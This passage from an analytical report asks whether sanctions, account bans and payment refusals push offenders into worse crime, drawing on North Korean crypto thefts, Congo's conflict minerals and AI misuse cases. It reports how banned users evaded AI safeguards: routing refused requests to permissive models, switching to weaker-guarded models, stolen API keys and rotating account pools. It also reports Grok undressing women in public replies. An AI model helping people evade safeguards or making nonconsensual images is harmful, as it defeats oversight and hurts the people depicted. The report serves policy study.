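The UN imposed its trade sanctions on North Korea because of the country's nuclear and missile programmes, not its hacking. If losing lawful exports pushes a state into crime, North Korea is the most likely place to see it. The table lists the main UN trade sanctions alongside some of the largest thefts that American authorities attribute to the country.

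| Date | Trade sanctions | Theft |
|---|---|---|
| October 2006 | Ban on trade in major weapons and on luxury imports | |
| February 2016 | | $81 million from Bangladesh's central bank |
| March 2016 | First limits on exports of coal and iron | |
| August–December 2017 | Bans on exports of coal, iron, seafood and textiles; order to send North Korean workers home | |
| March 2022 | | About $620 million from Ronin, a network used for an online game |
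| February 2025 | | About $1.5 billion from the exchange Bybit |
| October 2026 | | $6.3 billion from the exchange Binance |

North Korea was already attempting enormous thefts before the harshest trade sanctions. The North Korean hackers who robbed Bangladesh's central bank requested transfers of nearly $1 billion, most of which banks blocked or never carried out. This was a month before the first limits on North Korea's coal exports and more than a year before the full ban.

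The later sanctions could still have made theft more important to the government. By South Korean estimates, North Korea's exports fell from about $2.8 billion in 2016 to less than $300 million in 2018. But cryptocurrency was becoming much more valuable over the same period, and exchanges were holding more of it, so the thefts might have grown even if North Korea had been free to sell coal. There is no similar country with the same hackers but no sanctions to compare it with.

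The latest theft was worth more than twice North Korea's 2016 exports, if the country can spend the money. *FBI blames N. Korea's TraderTraitor for Binance theft* (Greig, 2026) reports that the hackers spent days moving the coins through thousands of apparently automated transactions. They were converting most of the money into Ethereum, another cryptocurrency, and the FBI expected them to use services that swap one coin for another within minutes (The Korea Times, *FBI says N. Korea responsible for over $6 bil. crypto theft*, 2026). American agencies published the hackers' wallet addresses and asked exchanges to block transactions from them. US agencies regard stolen cryptocurrency as a major source of money for North Korea's weapons (Radcliffe, *FBI Says North Korea Behind $6 Billion Binance Crypto Theft*).

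Blocking the stolen coins makes theft less rewarding, whereas banning coal exports makes the lawful alternative less rewarding and can leave theft as the best option. In the clinic example, the extortionist would have turned to bank fraud if no lawful job had been available when the exchange closed.

Trade sanctions may still be worthwhile if they slow the weapons programme. But a government that uses them should expect the target to look for other income, and should make theft harder at the same time.

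### Conflict minerals in eastern Congo

The clearest evidence that armed groups escalate after losing income comes from the Democratic Republic of Congo. In July 2010 the US Congress passed the Dodd-Frank Act, a financial reform law. Section 1502 requires companies on the US stock market to investigate whether their products contain tin, tantalum, tungsten or gold that has funded armed groups in or near Congo. Supporters hoped to weaken these groups by cutting off their money.

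The law allowed companies to buy Congolese minerals, but many found it easier to avoid the region than to trace every shipment. Congo's president also banned small-scale mining in three eastern provinces from September 2010 to March 2011. In April 2011 a coalition of large electronics companies stopped buying metal from smelters that couldn't prove its origin. Official exports of tin, tantalum and tungsten fell sharply. The gold trade suffered much less, because gold is easy to hide and smuggle.

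Before the law, armed groups controlled or regularly visited about half of the region's small mines, and they usually taxed the miners. At one mine, 12 soldiers charged each person 500 to 1,000 Congolese francs to enter.

Parker and Vadheim (2014), in *Resource Cursed or Policy Cursed*, a draft of their later article, use the economist Mancur Olson's distinction between "stationary" and "roving" bandits to explain why such a group might become more violent if the trade collapsed. A stationary bandit taxes the same people repeatedly, so it gains by protecting them from other robbers, while a roving bandit takes everything and moves on.

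In the model, a militia's most profitable tax takes half of what a mine produces. Suppose a mine produces $20,000 worth of tin a month. The militia can collect $10,000 every month, or take the whole $20,000 once, after which the miners can't work. It does better by taxing if it expects the trade to continue for years, but by looting if it expects the trade to end next month.

A lower tin price also makes other targets more attractive to militias. Farmers near the mine may have little to steal, but their income hasn't fallen with the price of tin. Gold mines are now worth more than tin mines, so a militia that has lost its tax revenue may attack a group that controls a gold mine. The groups at gold mines may then start looting too, because they can no longer count on keeping their mines.

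Events at Bisie, the largest tin mine in North Kivu province, fit this account. About 13,000 people lived there, including 3,000 miners who kept roughly half the ore they dug. Most of the miners had left by October 2010. According to a field report that Parker and Vadheim cite, armed groups robbed and harassed them on the road to the nearest trading town.

### How much did violence increase?

Parker and Vadheim (2017), in *Resource Cursed or Policy Cursed*, found that the law increased looting of civilians and shifted battles between militias towards gold-mining areas. They compared changes in violence in the 27 territories that the law and the mining ban affected most with changes in the rest of eastern Congo. They estimated that the monthly probability of looting rose by at least 143%.

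That article's data covered only 659 mines and ended in 2012. *More legislation, more violence* (Stoop, Verpoorten and van der Windt, 2018) repeated the analysis with 2,282 mines and extended it to 2015. Many of the added mines had been too remote or dangerous for surveyors to reach earlier. The table gives the results for an affected territory with the average number of gold mines, 47.

| Type of violence | Chance in a given month before the law | Increase, using data to 2012 | Increase, using data to 2015 |
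|---|---|---|---|
| Looting | 3.7% | 71% | 51% |
| Battles between armed groups | 12.7% | 41% | 44% |
| Violence against civilians | 11.9% | 47% | 28% |

A 51% increase in looting means the chance of at least one reported incident in a month rose from 3.7% to about 5.6%. These estimates multiply the effect of a single gold mine by 47, so they measure how much more the violence increased in a territory with 47 gold mines than in one with none. In the data to 2015, looting, battles and violence against civilians did not increase significantly in territories without gold mines.

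The results for tin, tantalum and tungsten are less alarming. Stoop and colleagues found no evidence that violence rose with the number of these mines, and weak evidence that looting fell in the longer run. This could mean that armed groups had left these areas, as the law's supporters wanted. But many miners had left too, so the people who stayed may have been no safer.

*The Dodd-Frank Act's Persistent Effect on Violence* (Rockmore, Rudstein and colleagues, 2026) is the most recent study and covers the years up to 2022. In affected areas with an average number of gold mines, the law increased the likelihood of a violent event by 69% and of a battle by 102%. The study found no consistent effect in areas with the other three minerals. The estimate for battles is less certain because it is no longer statistically significant when the analysis allows each territory its own long-term trend.

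### Objections to the Congo studies

Defenders of the law argue that its critics exaggerated the damage. *Exaggerating unintended effects* (Koch and Kinsbergen, 2018) describes competing accounts of how long the boycott lasted and how much of the trade it covered. The Enough Project, which campaigned for the law, points out that inspectors had certified 495 mines as free of conflict by December 2017. Certification benefits the people who work at those mines, but it doesn't show what the armed groups did after they left.

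Supporters can also cite *The Real Effects of Supply Chain Transparency Regulation* (Baik, Even-Tov and colleagues, 2024), which found that violence fell in areas with tin, tantalum and tungsten mines but rose in gold areas. The study's data begin in 2010, and it treats 2014, when companies first had to file reports, as the start of the law's effects. Rockmore and colleagues object that buyers and the Congolese government had reacted years earlier, so the study compares two periods after the law.

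Violence in a war zone is also hard to measure. The studies rely on a database compiled largely from news and aid organisations, which may have reported more incidents once the minerals became a political issue. From 2017 a new local monitoring project supplied a growing share of the reports, and by 2018 it was the only source for 38% of the violent events recorded in eastern Congo. Rockmore and colleagues excluded the events reported only by this project and still got a similar result for gold.

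The affected territories already had the most armed groups, so violence there might have increased anyway. Violence had followed similar trends in affected and unaffected territories before July 2010, which makes this less likely. But part of the army rebelled in 2012 and formed a new group, M23, in one of the affected provinces. Partly for this reason, Parker and Vadheim ended their draft's analysis in 2011. The longer studies include the rebellion, whose causes went well beyond the price of tin.

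None of these studies tracks individual armed groups to see whether they switched from taxing to looting. Some of the extra violence may have come from miners who lost their jobs and turned to robbery or joined a militia. Parker and Vadheim doubt that unemployment was the main cause, because it should have increased battles everywhere, but they increased only in gold areas. Even so, the studies measure the combined effect of armed groups losing tax revenue and ordinary people losing wages.

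Trade bans can also cause violence by creating new profits. *Wildlife and Conflict* estimates that international bans on trade in wild animals and trees made conflict about 40% more likely in those species' habitats. After the bans on wild trees, harvesting moved to countries with weaker governments, where armed groups fought over the proceeds. Many of the armed groups in Congo, by contrast, were replacing money they had lost.

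### Why the responses differed

Evil Corp could easily replace its lost income by committing the same crime against the same kind of victim, under a new name or with LockBit's software. A militia that lost the taxes it collected on tin could try to take over a gold mine, but this usually meant fighting whoever was there. Some groups found milder substitutes. UN investigators, cited by Stoop and colleagues, reported that armed groups went into charcoal, cannabis and palm oil after the law. Escalation is less likely when an offender can replace lost income in ways like these.

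The Congolese groups also already had weapons, so soldiers who had been taxing miners at gunpoint could rob them the next day with almost no extra effort. A ransomware gang would need new accomplices to attack people physically. But if it has already copied a clinic's records, it has everything it needs to threaten the patients.

Finally, a militia that lives on taxes needs local people to tolerate it and keep working. *On the Origins of the State* (Sánchez de la Sierra, 2018) found that when demand for tantalum ore rose, armed groups settled at the mines and protected them, and that villagers were better off with such a group than without one. The boycott took away the groups' reason to behave this way. Evil Corp never depended on its victims' goodwill, so sanctions couldn't remove that restraint. It does need victims to believe it will return their files, so it has a reason to keep its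 promises as long as some of them can pay. North Korea's hackers need nothing more from an exchange once they have its coins, so they have a reason to stop only if they can't steal the coins or can't spend them.

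## What do people who misuse AI for money do when they are cut off?

After an AI company bans a user, it may notice if they return under another name, but it can't tell whether a user who stays away has quit crime or moved to a rival's model. Anthropic's reports describe in detail what people did before a ban but seldom cover what they did afterwards. Nobody seems to have published a study that follows banned users from one service to another.

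Websites that sell fake nude images are easier to track, because outsiders can estimate their traffic and see which payment methods they offer. Payment companies, advertising platforms, app stores and courts have tried to cut off some of these sites.

### Extortionists and fraudsters who lost their accounts

Anthropic banned the extortionist who used Claude Code against at least 17 organisations. It also began building a detector for similar activity and shared technical details with partners. The extortionist still had the stolen files and could go on demanding money for them or sell them. There is no public record of what the extortionist did after the ban, so the case doesn't show whether they quit, moved elsewhere or escalated.

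The extortionist had planned for victims who refused to pay. The ransom notes set deadlines of 48 to 72 hours. In one note that Anthropic reconstructed, refusal would set off a timed series of punishments, including reports to regulators, publication of personal data, leaks to competitors and financial fraud. A ban on ransom payments would not stop the extortionist from making money through fraud. But the extortionist made this plan before losing the accounts, and may never have carried it out.

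Anthropic's September 2026 report describes more people who misused Claude for money. The company chose its most notable cases, so they may not be typical.

| Offender | Source of money | Change in behaviour on record |
|---|---|---|
| Suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters | Extortion, sale of stolen data and card records | Ran attacks through victims' AI accounts, though not in response to any reported ban |
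| A Russian-speaking intruder | Extortion or sale of data from hotel-booking and financial platforms | Began attacking AI companies, with no reported obstacle to the old targets |
| A Russian- and Ukrainian-speaking group | Fake discount access to Claude, theft of customers' logins | None |
| An app studio based in China | Dating apps with AI personas | None |

The intruder's change of target may not have been displacement. The intruder may have moved from hotels to AI companies because AI companies looked more valuable, much as the 'Ndrangheta moved into cocaine because it paid better than kidnapping. After stealing AI credentials from one company that serves the AI industry, the intruder attacked about thirty AI companies in four days, trying to reach a version of Claude that Anthropic hadn't released yet. Every attempt failed. Nothing in Anthropic's account suggests that hotels had become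 harder to rob or had stopped paying.

The dating-app studio shows why a ban by one company may not be enough. Over two weeks in April 2026, more than 4,700 AI personas talked to at least 25,000 people on the studio's apps. Users had to buy coins to keep chatting, and the studio told them everyone they met was human. Claude wrote the personas' messages, but other companies' models produced the pictures and suggested replies for the real people the studio hired for video calls. The studio could therefore have asked an existing supplier to replace Claude. Anthropic shared its findings with other AI companies, which could make a replacement harder to find. Anthropic didn't report whether the apps survived.

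A ban would hurt some offenders much more. According to Anthropic's 2025 report, North Korean workers who got remote jobs under false pretences seemed unable to do basic technical tasks, or even write professional messages, without AI. If such a worker lost access to every capable model, the employer would probably notice and stop paying, but losing only Claude would matter less.

### How banned users get back in

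The clearest case of someone returning after being cut off is a platform that sold access to AI models. Its customers were life scientists in countries where Anthropic doesn't offer its services, and some of them were doing research that could make viruses more dangerous. Anthropic banned the accounts behind the platform in May 2026. The operator was back within days, and within weeks was using new subscriptions under new identities. When Claude would refuse a request, the platform sent it to a more permissive model.

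The operator kept the same business but changed how it got access, which is tactical displacement. Its return shows that a ban can fail quickly, but we can't infer from it how often bans do. Anthropic's reports will contain far more examples of people who come back than of people who quit, because it can detect only those who come back.

Large companies have also returned after bans. Anthropic accuses operators affiliated with the Chinese company Alibaba of using thousands of fraudulent accounts to collect Claude's answers as training data for Alibaba's models. When Anthropic banned one group of nearly 5,000 accounts, the operators quickly switched to a second group. Zhipu, another Chinese AI developer, reportedly gave up on extracting hacking skills from Claude Fable, Anthropic's strongest generally available model, because its safeguards got in the way. Zhipu's employees then turned to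 an older Claude model and a rival American one, which they thought had weaker safeguards. Strong safeguards can therefore protect one model but send the same users to less protected ones.

A lone scammer has much less money and staff than Alibaba, but can buy access from similar resellers. The dating-app studio did this, which let it switch to new accounts as it lost old ones.

Other offenders use stolen access. An API key is a code that lets a program use an AI model, with the usage billed to the key's owner. ShinyHunters affiliates found API keys while breaking into companies, then used them to run their own attacks. They used one key for about three weeks and broke into a French retail chain during that time. Banning the attackers' own accounts could not have stopped this, because the activity appeared to come from an innocent customer.

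A banned user who steals an API key to regain access commits another crime and leaves someone else with the bill. But people would steal keys even if AI companies never banned anyone, because stolen keys provide free computing, hide the user's identity, and can be sold. Bans probably make the keys more valuable, since banned users need another way to get access, but testing this would require records of thefts or black-market prices before and after a wave of bans.

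Restrictions on access have also created customers for new frauds. The Russian- and Ukrainian-speaking group in the table offered cheap access to Claude, secretly gave its customers a different model, and installed software that stole their logins. It then sold the logins to other resellers. Some customers presumably wanted only a discount, so bans and regional restrictions can't explain all of the demand.

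None of these extortion and fraud cases shows an offender switching to an open-weight model after a ban. The Malian surveillance system that kept running on local models is a better example, but its builder apparently worked for a state. Extortionists may see little reason to run a model themselves while they can still buy or steal access to a stronger one.

### Are the remaining attackers more dangerous?

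In *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) analysed 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious hacking between March 2025 and March 2026. They chose accounts with enough detail to show which attack techniques the users had asked for. They scored each account's risk from 0 to 100, based on how threatening the user seemed, how much the model contributed, and what damage the activity did or could do.

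The share of accounts rated medium risk or higher rose from 33.5% in the first half of the year to 56.1% in the second. This could mean that banned attackers came back and did something worse, but the analysis can't show whether they did. It counts each account as a separate attacker, so a person who returned under a new name would count twice. It also includes spies and others who weren't after money.

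A selection effect could produce the same rise. Suppose Anthropic banned 100 accounts in the first half, 33 of them risky. If 41 of the 67 less risky users then gave up and nobody else changed, the second half would have 33 risky accounts out of 59, or 56%. Guru and colleagues say the number of attackers is growing, which makes this explanation less likely. They acknowledge that better detection may account for some of the rise.

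Better models are a more plausible cause than lost income. Attackers increasingly used Claude inside networks they had already entered, where earlier models were less useful. Requests for help with finding user accounts on a victim's network rose by 8.9%, while requests for help with phishing fell by 8.6%. Anthropic argues that AI has made attacks much cheaper without greatly changing what they earn, so victims who were once not worth the effort are now profitable. These lower costs would lead attackers to do more harm even if every previous victim had paid.

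To tell whether lost income causes attackers to escalate, researchers would need to know how much the attackers earned before and after a ban or a fall in ransom payments. The 832 accounts contain requests to an AI model, and these seldom include information about earnings.

### How "nudify" sites make money

A "nudify" site uses AI to turn an ordinary photo of someone into a fake nude. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue's *Mapping the ‘Nudify’ Tools Ecosystem* (2026) found 181 websites that can make sexual images or videos from photos of real people. Together they had more than 40 million unique visitors a month between December 2025 and March 2026. Some of the sites are general image editors or face-swapping tools with poor safeguards, so not all visitors wanted fake nudes.

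Most sites give new users a few free images and then charge for more. A credit for one image typically costs between 10 and 50 cents, and subscriptions cost about $10 to $20 a month. Sites also pay affiliates, who advertise them in return for a share of the sales. One site claims to have paid affiliates more than $2.6 million, at rates of up to 40%. If this is true, the affiliates brought in at least $6.5 million in sales.

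Nudify sites typically build on open-weight image models such as Stable Diffusion and Flux, so they don't need an account with a large AI company. They still need customers, payments and a working website. Lakatos reviewed 85 of these sites in *AI nudifiers continue to reach millions and make millions* and found signs that Amazon or Cloudflare provided hosting or delivery for 62. Users could log in with Google on 53.

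### Payments that look like something else

Cutting off card payments should hurt a business that sells cheap images to casual customers, as it hurt booters that lost PayPal. The names of Square, Stripe and PayPal appear on dozens of the 181 sites. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue didn't check whether those companies handled the payments, and found no evidence that they knew what the sites were selling.

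Researchers who followed the payment process at 28 sites found that options to "pay by card" led through cryptocurrency businesses. The customer sees a card form, but the site receives cryptocurrency, so a bank may see only a transfer to a cryptocurrency business. At least four of the 28 sites accepted Telegram Stars, a currency that users of the messaging app can buy through Apple or Google. One site with more than a million visitors a month was recruiting people to collect payments through their personal accounts, and advertised earnings of $1,000 to $5,000 a month.

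This looks like tactical displacement, similar to the false business codes that medicine sellers gave to card networks. The recruitment does some extra harm by drawing new people into the trade. But the Institute examined the sites only once, so it couldn't see which had lost a card processor or what each had done before. Some may have chosen cryptocurrency from the start because they expected banks to refuse them.

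Nobody has shown how many customers sites lose when they use these workarounds. Comparing a nudify site's registrations with its sales, as researchers did for the booter Lizard Stresser, would help measure the loss. Indirect card payments may put off fewer people than Bitcoin did, because customers no longer have to understand cryptocurrency.

### Advertisements, apps and lawsuits

Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, promised in June 2025 to crack down on ads for nudify tools. Indicator's *Meta is still running thousands of ads for AI nudifiers* (2026) counted more than 25,000 of these ads on Meta's platforms in 2025, and at least 4,431 that appeared after 4 December. Another Indicator audit, *Meta ran at least 11,000 ads for AI nudifiers this year*, found that at least 5,909 of the ads promoted websites or came from publishers that Indicator had already reported to Meta.

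These figures mostly show weak enforcement. The sellers could keep advertising, so we can't learn much from the figures about what they would do if they couldn't. Even under a complete advertising ban, they might not lose many customers at first. Between December 2025 and February 2026, only 2.7% of visits to the ten largest sites in the Institute for Strategic Dialogue's sample came from display advertising. More than half came from people who went straight to the site, and another quarter came from ordinary search results. Some of those people may have first heard of the site from an advertisement, so a ban could have a larger effect in the long term.

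Some of the advertisements Indicator found seemed to lead to services that cheated customers without producing any nudes. If nudify sellers had switched to cheating their own customers, the displacement would be benign, because the women in the photos would be better off. Indicator suspects instead that scammers had joined a popular trend. The two explanations would have opposite implications for policy, since the first involves sellers leaving the trade and the second involves newcomers.

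App stores acted more effectively, at least in limiting what people could find. In March 2026, the Institute's researchers easily found nudify apps in Apple's and Google's stores. By June, the same searches no longer returned them. The researchers did not track what the developers or their customers did next. Both could still have used websites or one of at least 36 bots on Telegram.

Indicator's *San Francisco's city attorney sued the operators of 22 AI nudifiers* reports that the lawsuit led to two settlements and the shutdown of 11 websites in California. These shutdowns are the closest thing to quitting in the evidence on nudify sellers. But a site that closes in California may still have customers elsewhere, and its operator may own other sites. The Institute found at least 12 groups of sites whose shared features suggested a common operator, and it thinks some operators keep several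 sites partly in case they lose one.

Indicator's *Nonconsensual nude generators had another banner year* (2025) found that ten leading nudify sites together received more than 10 million visits in October 2025, 4% more than six months earlier. One well-known site, Clothoff, had 1.98 million visits, more than double its monthly average from December 2024 to May 2025. If Clothoff was among the ten, it gained more visits than the whole group did, so the other nine together probably lost visits. That would fit customers moving from one site to another, although traffic figures can't identify individual customers.

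The ten largest sites on the Institute's list received 161 million visits in three months, or about 54 million a month. This is five times Indicator's figure for October, but the Institute counted a wider range of tools and the two lists may have few sites in common, so the difference doesn't mean that the trade grew fivefold that winter.

### Civitai banned models of real people

Payment pressure had a clearer effect on Civitai, a website where people share AI image models and generate pictures. Some users shared small add-on models that reproduce a particular person's face or body, and others used these models to make sexual images of that person without consent. In May 2025, Civitai's card processor cut it off. According to 404 Media's *Civitai, Site Used to Generate AI Porn, Cut Off*, after 23 May users could no longer start memberships or buy Buzz, the currency they spent on generating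 images.

Civitai had already tried to satisfy the processor by banning some kinds of adult content and restricting images of real people. After losing the processor anyway, it banned all models designed to imitate real people. According to 404 Media's *Civitai Ban of Real People Content Deals Major Blow*, the company told users that specialist payment partners required this before talks could continue, and it also mentioned new laws in the United States and Europe. Tensor.Art, another site for sharing models, then announced "temporary" restrictions on pornography and models of celebrities. 404 Media's *Payment Processors Are Pushing AI Porn Off Its Biggest Platforms* attributes these to pressure from payment processors too.

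Civitai gave up part of its business to keep the rest. The simple model of an offender's choices predicts this for a company with plenty of lawful customers, because it loses less by dropping abusive AI models than by going without card payments. A nudify site that dropped its abusive images would have little left to sell, so it has more reason to look for another payment method. The first processor's refusal might have achieved less if every other processor had also turned Civitai away whatever it did, because changing its rules would not have won back any payments.

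*Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks* cites Civitai as a platform that turned to cryptocurrency when ordinary payment processors withdrew. The company still wanted card payments badly enough to change its rules, which makes that concession more informative.

The users' response is less clear. Their income or hobby depended on models that many people had already downloaded, and Civitai couldn't delete those copies. Researchers have identified nearly 35,000 publicly available models of real people since late 2022. Between December 2025 and March 2026, the Institute for Strategic Dialogue found 467 posts, mostly on the anonymous forum 4chan, that mentioned one model-hosting site. Users often shared links to it, so they evidently still had somewhere to find models. But the Institute didn't measure how many people stopped making models after Civitai's ban.

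### MrDeepfakes closed

MrDeepfakes, one of the largest websites for fake pornographic videos, opened in 2018, a week after Reddit closed a forum for such videos. According to CBS News' *AI-generated porn site Mr. Deepfakes shuts down*, users could buy and sell custom videos of celebrities or private individuals. The site closed in May 2025, after a company stopped providing it with a critical service.

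*Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks* measured activity on 4chan and two other pornographic sites, which it calls Website A and Website B. The closure came a week after the US House passed the Take It Down Act, which makes it a crime to publish intimate images without consent, including AI-generated ones. The study treats the two events as a single shock.

To estimate how much activity there would have been without the shock, the researchers built a "synthetic control" for each section that contained fake images. They combined other pornographic sections of the same site in proportions that had closely matched that section's past activity, then compared the result with actual activity over the next 23 weeks. As a check, they repeated the calculation for the other sections and ranked all the sections by how far each departed from its prediction, with the largest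 departure first.

| Section and activity | Average weekly difference from the prediction | Rank |
|---|---|---|
| Website A, posts of fakes | +737 | 1st of 27 |
| Website A, newly active contributors | +111 | 1st of 27 |
| Website B, posts labelled AI-generated | +103 | 1st of 51 |
| Website B, newly active contributors of AI-generated posts | +11 | 1st of 56 |
| Website B, posts labelled fakes | +17 | 23rd of 43 |
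| Website B, posts labelled celebrities | −65 | 8th of 48 |
| 4chan, posts on the adult requests board | +3,294 | 1st of 10 |

The closure of MrDeepfakes clearly didn't reduce activity on these sites. The researchers conclude that activity mainly moved elsewhere. Some of its users very probably did move, but the increases may have other causes.

The size of the increases is one reason to doubt that they came entirely from former MrDeepfakes users. MrDeepfakes collected about 49,000 posts in seven years, an average of roughly 130 a week. The increase on Website A alone was more than five times that. MrDeepfakes may have been busier in its last years, but its former users would still have had to post much more than before to account for all the growth.

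The timing doesn't fit well on Website A either. Posts there began to rise above the prediction in mid-March, several weeks before the House vote and the closure. The researchers suggest that users may have anticipated the American law or reacted to a British deadline for websites to assess illegal content. The 4chan data have a different problem. An incident took the site offline from 14 to 25 April, and the number of posts was still recovering when the period after the shock began.

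AI tools were also improving during these months. The synthetic control can remove a trend that affects all pornography on a site, but better image models would mainly increase posts in the AI image sections. Those sections could have outgrown the others even if MrDeepfakes had stayed open. On Website B, the "AI-generated" label can also include pictures of people who don't exist.

The study counts posts and contributors, so it can't show what happened to people who sold videos on MrDeepfakes. They may have found customers on other sites, taken unpaid requests, or stopped. On 4chan, many people make fake nudes for free. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue found that other users praise these creators as "wizards", although some of the creators also post payment links. A seller who joined them would have lost the income but continued to cause harm.

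Such a change could also make the victims easier to hurt. In a sample of 1,000 opening posts from 4chan's adult requests board, 86.1% asked for fake sexual images. Most seemed to be about private individuals, whom users often described as girlfriends, wives, colleagues or classmates. But the sample covers months before and after MrDeepfakes closed, so it doesn't show that the site's users switched from celebrities to people they knew.

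### What customers do when a free tool closes

Customers, as well as sellers, can respond to a closure. In the winter of 2025–26, people on X replied to women's photographs by asking Grok, the platform's AI chatbot, to undress the women. xAI, Grok's developer, limited image generation to paying users on 9 January 2026 and added safeguards against undressing on 14 January. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue counted more than 428,000 posts from November through March that asked Grok to change a woman's clothes or appearance. Most were posted between late December and 11 January, with about 33,000 in February and 15,000 in March.

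Requests fell sharply once Grok largely stopped fulfilling them. Some people probably lost interest, since asking had taken only one reply. Others may have moved to nudify sites, and many may have joined in only because Grok was in the news. The count of requests covers public posts on X, so it can't distinguish between these groups. People who wanted to humiliate a woman in front of her followers also lost Grok's public replies to her, which a private website doesn't offer.

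### Better images or lost income?

Nudify sites have become more harmful in at least one way. Indicator's *AI nudifiers pivot to video* found that more of them could turn a single photo into a sexual pose or a short explicit video. Indicator published this about two weeks after the Take It Down Act passed, and the timing might suggest that sellers were reacting to pressure.

New technology explains the change more simply. Cheap video models had become available, so a seller could offer videos whether its income was rising or falling. The largest sites also still had plenty of visitors. Competition may also have encouraged sites to add video, because the growing number of tools had pushed down the price of an image, and video gave sites something more to charge for. Lower prices also reduce a seller's income, but because of rival sellers rather than a payment refusal.

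If losing payments pushed sellers towards worse material, sites that lost a card processor should have added explicit videos sooner than similar sites that kept one. Researchers could test this by recording each site's payment methods and products every month. They could also check whether operators who can no longer sell images begin to blackmail the people in them, which is the escalation that would worry victims most. None of the closures described here led to a reported case of this, but such blackmail could be hard to trace to the operator of a nudify site, because a victim might not know which website made the image and other people could use it for blackmail too.

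## How can a proposed measure against AI misuse be judged?

A government or company usually has to choose a measure before it knows how offenders will respond. Four questions can help it to predict the response:

- Whose reward does the measure lower?
- What else can those people do with the skills and tools they already have?
- Does the worse option have its own payer?
- Who is left if the people who want money quit?

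The table applies them to six measures.

| Measure | Whose reward falls | What else they can do | Does a worse option have its own payer? | Who is left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Account ban | Anyone who depends on that company's model | Use another model, a reseller or a stolen key | Yes, because victims and buyers can still pay | Offenders with good substitutes, spies |
| Customer identity check | People who need many accounts or anonymity | Borrow an identity, use an open-weight model | Yes, for the same reason | Offenders with false or stolen identities |
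| Payment-processor refusal | Sellers with many casual customers | Take cryptocurrency, disguise the payments | Possibly, if sellers blackmail the people in their images | People who make images for free |
| Ban on paying extortion | Gangs that attack the organisations covered | Attack others, sell the data | Yes, if patients or customers can pay | Spies, hacktivists, people who want notoriety |
| Action against money laundering | Everyone who cashes out by the same route | Find another route | Only if the worse crime uses a different route | Offenders with their own launderers |
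| Better backups and recovery | Gangs that encrypt files | Steal data and threaten to publish it | Yes, if victims pay for secrecy | Data thieves, saboteurs |

An account ban doesn't remove any of the people offenders get money from, so it gives most offenders no special reason to switch to a worse crime. The exception is an offender who needed AI more for the milder crime than for the worse one. For example, a fraudster who can't write convincing messages without a model might still be able to threaten people by phone.

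### Can AI companies keep banned users out?

AI companies have begun to use identity checks, which can make replacement accounts harder to get. SC Media's *Anthropic updates privacy policy to require government ID for some users* (2026) reports that from July 2026 Anthropic could ask for a selfie and a passport or driving licence. A spokesperson said this applied to a small group of users whose accounts the company had flagged but not banned. Anthropic's help page, *Identity verification on Claude*, describes wider uses, including access to certain capabilities and routine checks.

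OpenAI has a stricter rule for organisations that want its advanced models. According to Wallstreetcn's *什么！ChatGPT也要刷脸实名认证了？*, one identity document can verify only one organisation every 90 days. This would seriously hinder large operations. The operators that Anthropic linked to Alibaba had nearly 5,000 accounts in one group, and verifying that many within 90 days would take nearly 5,000 people's documents.

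A lone extortionist needs only one account and might pay somebody else to pass the identity check for it. A nudify site already recruits people to collect payments through their personal accounts, so a reseller could recruit people to pass identity checks. An attacker with a stolen API key doesn't need to pass a check, because the key's owner already has.

OpenAI makes stolen logins less useful in Trusted Access for Cyber, a programme that gives security researchers capabilities withheld from ordinary accounts. Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access* explains that individual members must prove their identity and, since September 2026, log in with a credential stored on a physical device. Those who don't can still use ChatGPT with standard access. OpenAI's *Accelerating the cyber defense ecosystem that protects us all* (2026) argues that access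 should "scale with trust, validation, and safeguards".

Restricting only the strongest capabilities may do little about ordinary fraud. Nimmo (2025), in *Disrupting malicious uses of AI*, reported that offenders mostly used OpenAI's models to speed up familiar methods. A weaker model can often do that too. Checking every user would reach more fraudsters but also burden millions of lawful users. Wallstreetcn quotes one commenter who would rather switch to a local model than show identification.

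Resellers are a larger gap because many of a reseller's customers may share one API key. OpenAI then sees a single user and can only block all of them or none. Since 20 November 2026, services have needed OpenAI's approval to pass on direct access to its models. Huxiu's *OpenAI“招安”孙宇晨* (2026) says these services must maintain the same safeguards as OpenAI, investigate suspected violations, and help prevent users banned by one service from moving to another. They can also attach a code called a SafetyID to each customer, which lets OpenAI tell customers apart without learning who they are.

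This blocks several substitutes at once, but only for OpenAI's models. Huxiu points out that many resellers also offer Claude, Gemini and Chinese models, so a customer can easily switch. The rule also exempts apps that use a model in their own features, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Adds Review and Approval Before Direct Model Access* (2026). So a business like the Chinese studio behind the dating apps with AI personas would not need this approval, although OpenAI's other rules would still apply.

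Unapproved resellers will probably survive too. Some use pools of stolen, leaked or discounted accounts and charge 5% to 30% of the official price. But using them is risky. *Your Agent Is Mine*, a study that Huxiu describes, tested 28 paid resellers and 400 free ones. Nine inserted malicious code, 17 tried to steal decoy cloud credentials, and one stole cryptocurrency. An extortionist who uses such a reseller may be robbed, so a ban can cost the extortionist money even when it doesn't cut off access to AI.

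Rules that exclude lawful customers can help these resellers. EconoTimes' *Anthropic and OpenAI Set Different Rules for AI Model Access* (2026) reports that Anthropic's policy bars people in unsupported regions and companies based there or controlled by owners there. Some of those customers will buy from resellers instead, which makes offenders harder to find among the many harmless users.

### Which measures against the money leave a worse option open?

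In August 2025, 47 American attorneys general wrote to Visa, Mastercard, PayPal and other payment companies about sexual deepfakes (NAAG, *State and Territory Attorneys General Urge Tech and Payment Platforms*, 2025). Missoula Current reports that the attorneys general want these companies to look for and remove sellers of deepfake tools, much as Visa and Mastercard stopped processing payments on Pornhub in 2020.

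Active searching matters because sellers open new accounts. The campaign against pirated software worked best when one company pursued every new account. Payment companies would likewise have to make test purchases, since some nudify sites hide a cryptocurrency payment behind an ordinary card form. The attorneys general also wrote to Google, Microsoft and Yahoo. Search results bring the largest nudify sites about a quarter of their visits, so search engines could keep away customers whom refusing card payments would not stop.

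Britain's planned ban on ransom payments would not stop gangs from demanding money from patients. Patients are therefore safer if hospitals store fewer old records and can quickly warn them not to pay.

Action against money laundering has the advantage that it can affect both the milder and the worse crime. In the clinic example, closing the exchange also made threats against patients unprofitable. Its weakness is enforcement. The Cabinet Office says Britain has sanctioned 63 Russian-speaking ransomware criminals since 2024, but according to Martin, the authorities did not open their first investigation into a suspected breach of cyber sanctions until 2026.

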